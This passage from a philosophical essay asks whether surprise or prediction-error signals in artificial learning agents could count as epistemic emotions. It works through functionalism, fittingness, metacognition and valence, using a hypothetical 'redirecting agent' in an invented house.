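A description of a system shows where its designers sent a signal, but not how much difference the signal makes. An experimenter could measure this by changing the signal and leaving everything else alone. For an agent that is about to open the hidden door, the test could work as follows:

1. Save the agent's complete state just before the door opens.
2. Run one copy normally and record its actions, attention, memory and learning.
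3. Run a second copy with the same images and random numbers, but hold the surprise signal at its usual level for the corridor.
4. List the differences between the two copies.
5. Raise the signal in another copy when nothing unexpected has happened, and check whether the same changes appear.

Both copies in the first comparison receive the image of the open door, so any difference between them must come from the surprise signal, not the new information. Suppose the normal copy stops walking, stores the event and raises its learning rate. If the second copy only stops walking, the signal controls memory and learning, and the stopping comes from what the policy has learned about open doors.

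The experimenter must compare the copies before their experiences diverge. If one turns left and the other right, they soon receive different images and store different memories, and almost everything about them differs. Giving both copies the same fixed sequence of images avoids this problem but hides any effects that depend on what the agent chooses to look at.

Some of the experiments above contain parts of this test. Schillaci and colleagues fixed the exploration noise, which blocked one effect of their signal and left the others in place. Pîslar and colleagues came closer to isolating surprise, because their blind trigger let the agent keep exploring without information about when its estimates had failed. Di Nepi and colleagues removed the whole memory, which eliminated both its storage and its response to surprise. A better control would keep the memory but update it at a constant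 rate, or in response to surprise values taken from unrelated inputs.

Setting a signal to zero can give a misleading picture of what it does. Agent57's network learned with a novelty reward among its inputs, so a long run of zeros might disrupt its behaviour just because the network had rarely received such a run. Replacing the signal with a typical value from an uneventful moment would be safer. Training a new agent without the signal would test something different, because that agent could learn other ways to achieve the same result.

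The number of effects also depends on how the experimenter divides up the system. A network that produces both actions and value estimates could count as one part or two. Researchers would therefore need to agree on a list of effects before the test, and the human evidence suggests including the current action, attention, memory and belief revision.

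## Whether a signal with these effects would be an emotion

Existing agents connect an error signal to one or two parts of their processing, but an engineer could connect it to more. Imagine a redirecting agent, in which a large prediction error stops the current action, turns the camera and memory towards the unexpected event, speeds up learning, and keeps doing so until the agent has explained the event. When the hidden door in the invented house opens, this agent stops in the corridor and investigates. A short argument leads to the conclusion that such an agent would have an emotion:

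1. What makes a state an emotion is what it does, so any state that does what an emotion does is that emotion.
2. What an epistemic emotion does is redirect processing in response to how expectations meet the world.
3. Some agent has a signal that does this.
4. Therefore, that agent has an epistemic emotion.

The first premise is a form of functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their causes and effects and not on the material that produces them. Functionalists think of emotions much as we think of mousetraps, which can be wood or plastic as long as they catch mice. The conclusion leaves open whether the agent consciously feels anything. Functionalists treat that as a separate question, but some critics think nobody can settle whether the signal is an emotion without answering it.

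### Does an emotion need a feeling?

Meylan's *Epistemic Emotions* (2014) lists five features that theorists widely accept as necessary for an emotion: it is felt, comes with changes in the body, is pleasant or unpleasant, presents its object as good or bad in some respect, and can be correct or incorrect. Meylan allows that people can have an emotion without noticing it, but not without feeling it. If she is right, no set of effects could be enough to make a signal an emotion, so the first premise is false.

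The psychologist William James gave the body an even larger role. In his 1884 theory, a person perceives something exciting, the body reacts, and the feeling of those reactions is the emotion. An agent without a body that reacts could not have an emotion of this kind. But James limited his theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, in a passage quoted in *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024). He set aside the feelings of interest and excitement that go with thinking and have no obvious bodily effect, so interest falls outside the theory as he stated it. Surprise may too, since few surprised people show it on their faces and the evidence about the heart and skin is mixed. The objection from the body is therefore weaker for epistemic emotions than for fear. The objection from feeling remains, because James still called the states he set aside feelings.

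Vaidya argues that a person can be angry without feeling it. Suppose someone harms a man who has practised breathing exercises for years. The man slows his heart and calms himself until he feels almost nothing, but he still judges that the other person wronged him and may act on this judgement later. Vaidya concludes that the judgement is essential to anger, while the feeling and the bodily state are not. A critic might say that the man passes through a series of different angers, each with its own feeling and bodily state. Vaidya answers that there would then be a new kind of anger whenever the man's pulse dropped slightly, even if he noticed no difference. Other critics find anger without any feeling absurd, and he replies only that it is possible.

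That last reply is not very convincing, because the man may have stopped being angry and merely still believe that someone wronged him. The argument is also difficult to apply to surprise. An hour after the panel opened in the corridor, the man who was on the phone still judges that it contradicted his expectations, but he is no longer surprised, so surprise, at least, needs more than a judgement.

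Even if Vaidya is right about anger, he only partly supports the first premise, because he replaces the feeling with a judgement rather than a set of effects. His argument is about machines with general intelligence, which an agent trained to drive in a simulator does not have. He also denies that machines could have rage, which he thinks requires a feeling. To extend his view to surprise, one would have to show that surprise is more like anger than rage.

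Vaidya uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness to help separate emotion from conscious feeling. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it to reason, speak and control its actions. An experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. In the redirecting agent, the alarm about the door influences action, memory and learning, so it partly meets the definition of access consciousness. None of the five marks of global redirection measures phenomenal consciousness. A functionalist can therefore say that the agent is surprised but may feel nothing, while Meylan would need to know whether it feels anything before calling it surprised.

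### Why call a learning signal an emotion?

Functionalists still need a reason to match a particular signal with an emotion. Broekens notes in *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* that researchers' labels are often open to dispute. In some theories, for example, emotions depend on how much control a person has over a situation. One computer model measured control by comparing the value of the agent's current situation with that of the next, which indicates how complete the agent's learned model is. Broekens finds it equally plausible to compare the best and worst values available next, which indicates how much choice the agent has.

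Joy resembles the reward prediction error used in Q-learning, but the resemblance could be misleading. The error correlates with dopamine activity, which correlates with euphoria. People enjoy a joke less each time they hear it, and the error also shrinks with repetition. Both joy and the error depend on what the person or agent expected. Broekens asks whether joy is therefore the same thing as the error, and thinks that only agreed tests could settle such questions.

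Each test would specify a learning task, the emotion that should appear, and changes to the task that are known to strengthen or weaken that emotion in people. Fear, for example, should fade once the danger has gone. Schützwohl's experiments could supply a similar test for surprise, in which an agent carries out a routine task until the display changes without warning. The agent should respond more slowly after a long routine than after a short one, slow down less if the routine had varied, and respond at almost its normal speed when the change appears again on the next trial. The designer of the redirecting agent built in the interruption but not these patterns, so finding them would be better evidence than the interruption alone.

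Broekens's discussion of fear gives some support to the first premise. Fear makes an animal flee or freeze at once, and freezing gives it time to take in information. An agent whose fear only changes its rewards or makes its actions more random loses this function. Broekens adds that waiting can help only where things change without the agent. Pausing for a second gains nothing in chess without a clock, so a fair test of surprise needs a setting where events continue while the agent stops, such as a busy street.

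However, he also suggests that an emotion in a robot could be a by-product with no effect on its behaviour and still help people to understand the robot. This conflicts with the first premise, that a signal without effects cannot be an emotion. For example, a lamp that turned red whenever a robot's prediction error was high would be useful to the robot's owner, but a functionalist would consider it a gauge rather than an emotion.

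### What makes an emotion epistemic?

The second premise defines epistemic emotions by their effects. Philosophers disagree about this definition, and some doubt that these emotions form a single group. In an influential 2010 essay, Adam Morton defined an epistemic emotion as one that successful inquiry requires. He also suggested defining it as an emotion directed at epistemic ends. His example is a researcher who has to find out whether some bottles contain carcinogens and worries about chemical processes she may have overlooked.

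Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock, in *A Fitting Definition of Epistemic Emotions*, reject both definitions. A scholar could do excellent research for money and fame without being curious, so inquiry does not strictly require curiosity. A completely depressed person may be unable to inquire into anything, but that does not make happiness an epistemic emotion. The second definition would include the guilt someone feels about knowing too little of her country's history. It would also allow a special class of emotions for winning at Trivial Pursuit.

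These objections matter for artificial agents because designers usually judge a curiosity reward by whether it helps the agent explore. That test is close to Morton's first definition and has the same weakness. A robot also needs a charged battery to explore, so helping exploration is poor evidence that a signal is an epistemic emotion.

Meylan doubts that anyone can define the class of epistemic emotions. She considers the idea that an emotion is epistemic if it presents its object as having an epistemic value, much as guilt presents an action as morally bad. She takes truth to be the basic epistemic value, and argues that being surprising or interesting is not a way of being true, because many surprising or interesting claims are false. She also argues that curiosity is a desire to know and not an emotion, because curiosity, unlike shame, can be satisfied. If she is right about this, even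 a perfect artificial copy of curiosity would be a desire.

Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock reply that an epistemic evaluation need not be about truth. Calling a belief justified is an epistemic evaluation, for example, but a justified belief can be false. In surprise, the evaluation concerns the person's expectations, which failed to match the world, rather than the surprising event.

Their own definition depends on fittingness, meaning whether an emotion suits its object. Surprise is fitting for a prisoner when all 50 members of a firing squad miss him, but not for a student who does badly on a hard exam after ignoring warnings about it and not studying. They count an emotion as epistemic if the basic condition for its being fitting involves an epistemic evaluation. Fear does not qualify, because it is fitting when something is dangerous, whatever anyone believes about it.

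An emotion can be useful without being fitting. If a demon threatens to kill someone unless she fears a harmless potato, fearing it would be useful but not fitting, because the potato is not dangerous. Similarly, if a designer tripled the reward for walking along the familiar corridor, the agent would have more reason to go there, but the corridor would be no more surprising.

If this account is correct, the second premise is incomplete. For the redirecting agent's signal to be an emotion, it must have the right effects, and there must be conditions under which it is fitting or unfitting.

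### Can the signal be wrong about the random screen?

The screen of random noise can serve as a test, because people who know what it is are not surprised by each new image. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock suggest rough conditions for three epistemic emotions and expect others to refine those conditions. The table shows how they apply to the house.

| Emotion | Fitting when | Hidden door, first opening | Random screen, once familiar |
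|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | the event conflicts with the agent's expectations | fitting | unfitting, because the agent expects random images |
| Puzzlement | the event has an explanation, but not one available to the agent | fitting until the agent understands the lever | unfitting, if the image is pure chance |
| Curiosity | a question has an answer that the agent does not know | fitting until the agent knows where the door leads | fitting, because the agent does not know the next image |

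The last entry is unexpected. By this condition, an agent that stays in front of the screen out of curiosity is wasting its time but is not mistaken about the screen, because there is always another image that it cannot predict. A stricter condition might require that the answer matter to the agent or help it understand something else.

Surprise at the screen would be a mistake, but it is hard to say that a raw prediction error is one. An error of 1.8 measures the distance between the prediction and the image, and that distance really is 1.8. The number would be wrong if it represented a conflict with expectations rather than a distance, but the number alone doesn't determine which it represents.

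Other signals can be wrong in a clearer sense. If an untrained critic gives the screen a signal of 1.8, that signal implies that training could remove all of the error, when it could remove none. The signal would be wrong even if it happened to lead the agent somewhere useful. Conversely, if the predictors in an ensemble all make the same mistake about the lever, their disagreement is zero, which wrongly implies that there is nothing left to learn.

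One objection is that such signals are wrong only relative to what their designers wanted them to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is also wrong in this way, and nobody thinks it has emotions. The redirecting agent, by contrast, investigates after an alarm and may find that there was nothing to explain. If it then cancels the alarm and becomes less sensitive to the screen, its own processing distinguishes false alarms from real ones. The standard of correctness would then affect what the agent does, rather than existing only in its designers' plans. This is a reasonable basis for fittingness, though not everyone will accept that a system can evaluate its expectations without understanding what it is doing.

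The account also needs to make clear what conflicts with an expectation. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock compare two series of eight coin tosses, HHTHTTTH and HHHHHHHH. With a fair coin, each has a probability of 1 in 256, a Shannon surprise of 8 bits and a contrast surprise of zero, but only the second should surprise anyone. The two series differ for an observer who allows for a trick coin. If she starts with a 1% belief that the coin has two heads, eight heads raise this to about 72%, while the mixed series reduces it to zero. An agent that considers only a fair coin has no reason to treat the two series differently, so whether its surprise is fitting depends on the range of explanations it can consider.

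A related question is whether surprise can be fitting when the expectation behind it is unreasonable. Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock describe someone who irrationally expects that perennial flowers will not return, and is surprised every spring when they do. They leave open whether this surprise is fitting. An agent that learned very slowly might still predict a closed door after 100 pulls of the lever had opened it. Each opening would really conflict with its expectation, but by then it should have learned to expect the door to open.

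### Does the agent have to represent its own mind?

Surprise and confusion seem to be about one's own beliefs, so it may seem that only a creature that can think about its beliefs can be surprised or confused. A network that calculates prediction errors has no concept of belief.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, reject this requirement. They describe curiosity as an attitude towards a question about the world, such as what is under a log. A failure to recognise or remember something can trigger curiosity, which then motivates a search, usually until the animal forms a belief that answers the question. The animal responds to its ignorance without representing itself as ignorant. Interest is similar, except that the animal can find the answer by watching.

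Some of their evidence comes from infants. Ten-month-olds who had seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall later banged it on a surface, while those who had seen an object float repeatedly dropped it. They seemed to be investigating the objects, and researchers do not assume that infants this young think about their own beliefs.

Carruthers and Williams also describe a study of adults with and without autism. In one task, participants could skip difficult trials, as monkeys do in similar experiments. In another, they rated their confidence in their answers. If both tasks depended on awareness of one's own uncertainty, people who did well on one should tend to do well on the other, but the correlation was nearly zero in both groups. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that the tasks could still involve two separate kinds of self-monitoring.

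Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, defends a second kind, which she calls procedural metacognition. She agrees that animals and infants need no concept of belief, but thinks they monitor their own mental activity. In her account, unconscious cues, such as how long it takes to remember something, produce a conscious feeling of confidence or uncertainty, which guides the next decision. She cites an experiment in which infants of 12 and 18 months pointed to one of two boxes to show where they thought a toy was. They could not reach the toy, but how long they searched was related to whether they had chosen the right box. Proust argues that memory strength alone would not explain this.

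The two views have different consequences for a network that does not represent its own mind. Under Carruthers and Williams's view, the network could still be curious, but only if it had a state that was directed at a particular question and ended when it found the answer. A prediction error of 2.0 does not specify a question. The redirecting agent would come closer if the open door made it look for the cause, and if it kept looking after discovering something unrelated.

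Proust's view is more demanding, because she thinks metacognition requires a conscious feeling that the person can use or ignore. Comparing predictions with results is not enough, she says, because the brain does this automatically when it controls movement. An agent can't use or ignore a standard curiosity reward in this way, because training pushes its policy towards whatever earned the reward. The agents that Assunção and colleagues tested are a better match. Their policies received surprise as an input and did not all learn to respond to it in the same way, so surprise influenced their decisions without determining them.

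Those agents had one part of what Proust describes, but nobody has shown that they had the conscious feeling. She argues that flexible decisions need conscious feelings, because feelings let an animal weigh its confidence against risk and reward on a common scale. If a network weighed its surprise against risk and reward as flexibly as an animal does, it might be conscious, or it might show that flexibility does not need consciousness. Proust's evidence comes from people and animals, so it cannot tell us which explanation is right.

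### Is surprise good or bad?

Ortony (2022), in *Are All “Basic Emotions” Emotions?*, proposes that every emotion must be about something, be conscious, and have a positive or negative valence. He denies that human surprise is an emotion because it is neither good nor bad in itself. A birthday party and a burglary can both be surprising. If Ortony is right, even a perfect copy of human surprise would not be an emotion.

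*Surprise as an Emotion*, a reply to Ortony, draws on a large body of research to argue that surprise does have a valence, either positive or negative. Such evidence fits a suggestion Meylan had considered earlier, that valence belongs to each episode of surprise and not to surprise in general, so surprise at the party would be positive and surprise at the burglary negative.

Some surprises seem neutral, which is a difficulty for this view. Meylan suspects that people believe in neutral surprises only because they equate surprise with a failed expectation. In her example, someone presses the button for a lift, waits a few seconds, and takes the stairs when it doesn't come. Meylan thinks most people would not call this failed expectation a surprise, even if the lift had always come before. If so, a neutral reaction to a failed expectation need not be a neutral surprise. Her example also counts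 against treating every prediction error as surprise. However, the cognitive-evolutionary model can explain the example more simply, because the mismatch may be too weak to cross the threshold for interruption.

The positive ratings of surprise that Noordewier and Gocłowska collected are also inconclusive, because they may partly describe the pleasure that followed the surprise. To find out whether surprise has a valence of its own, researchers would have to measure how people feel in the brief period before they know what a surprising event means. For now, it is safer to say that surprising experiences usually have a valence than that surprise itself does.

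### The sign problem

Valence is more awkward for artificial agents because designers can make the same error count as a reward or a penalty. When the hidden door opens with an error of 2.0, a curious agent with β at 0.5 earns a reward of 1.00. An agent with the same world model and the same error, but with β at −0.5, receives a penalty of 1.00.

Both signs have practical uses. SMiRL, a method that Glen Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards an agent for reaching states that are probable given those it has already experienced, and so penalises a form of Shannon surprise. This penalty is useful when disruptions are frequent and the agent has to work to keep things familiar. In Tetris, for example, the agent can keep the board familiar by clearing rows before the blocks pile up. In the quiet invented house, it might just stay in the corridor.

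Designers also penalise ensemble disagreement in some forms of offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect new experience. Strong disagreement suggests that the recordings cover a situation poorly, so a plan that depends on it may fail. An agent that can explore has a reason to seek out such situations, because visiting them would provide the missing data.

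One interpretation is that the designer's choice supplies the valence, so that the curious agent likes surprises and the cautious one dislikes them. The fact that a designer made the choice matters little, since people do not choose to find pain unpleasant either. But a number's sign is not a valence. In a task that never ends, adding 5 to every reward turns a penalty of 1.00 into a reward of 4.00. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the value of every action by 5 / (1 − 0.9), or 50, so the best action stays the same. The two agents still differ because, all else equal, larger errors make an outcome more valuable when β is positive and less valuable when it is negative.

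The sign of β is more like a lasting taste for surprises, which some people have and others lack, than like the valence of a particular surprise. A person can be delighted by a surprise party and horrified by a burglary on the same day, but an agent with a fixed β gets the same curiosity reward for a door that reveals a treasure as for one that reveals a pit, provided the prediction errors are equal.

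A second signal could distinguish the two doors. Suppose the agent values its situation at 1.0 before the door opens. Seeing treasure might raise this value to 3.0, and seeing a pit might lower it to −2.0. The prediction error could be the same in both cases, but the change in value would be positive for the treasure and negative for the pit. Broekens has proposed modelling joy and distress with the reward prediction error, which measures this kind of change. The valence of the agent's response would then depend on the event, although the response would look more like surprise followed by joy or distress than like surprise with its own valence.

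The sign that the designer assigns to the error therefore does not give it the valence that an emotion needs. If Ortony is right, human surprise is not an emotion, and neither is the error, though the two may be closely alike. If his critics are right, human surprise has a valence that the error lacks. Either way, prediction error alone is not an emotion, so the original argument can only work for an agent that also evaluates what has happened.

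Interest and confusion fit the signs slightly better. People rate interest as positive, and a reward for learning progress is also positive. Confusion is harder to match, because a single fixed β cannot reproduce both the wish to investigate and the wish to escape.

### Does any agent have such a signal?

The third premise is false for the agents examined here. Pîslar and colleagues' agent can interrupt what it is doing, but it does so in response to errors in predicting reward, not errors in predicting what it observes. In *AURA* and in Behrouz and colleagues' Titans, surprise changes what the system stores but doesn't interrupt what the system is doing.

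People meet this standard even though mild surprises do not always interrupt them, because large ones do. Someone who barely notices a new picture on the wall would stop if the wall fell down. Titans and *AURA* have no mechanism that would let surprise stop them, however large the error.

Emotions may also come in degrees, so that a memory that responds to surprise has a small part of the emotion. But the effects of surprise in people depend on one another. Stopping an activity frees attention for the event, attention helps the person explain it, and the explanation lets the activity resume. A robot with a surprise-gated memory and an unrelated emergency stop would have two of these effects without the coordination, so it would have parts of the emotion but not a weaker form of it.

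An engineer could probably build most of the redirecting agent from existing parts, except for a way to check whether it has explained an event. Without that check, the agent could not distinguish a false alarm from a real one or detect when it had answered its question. It could test whether the lever opened the hidden door by closing the door and pulling the lever again. If the door stayed shut, the agent would have to look for another cause. Every explanation of the random screen would fail, so the agent would also need a way to decide that there was nothing to explain.
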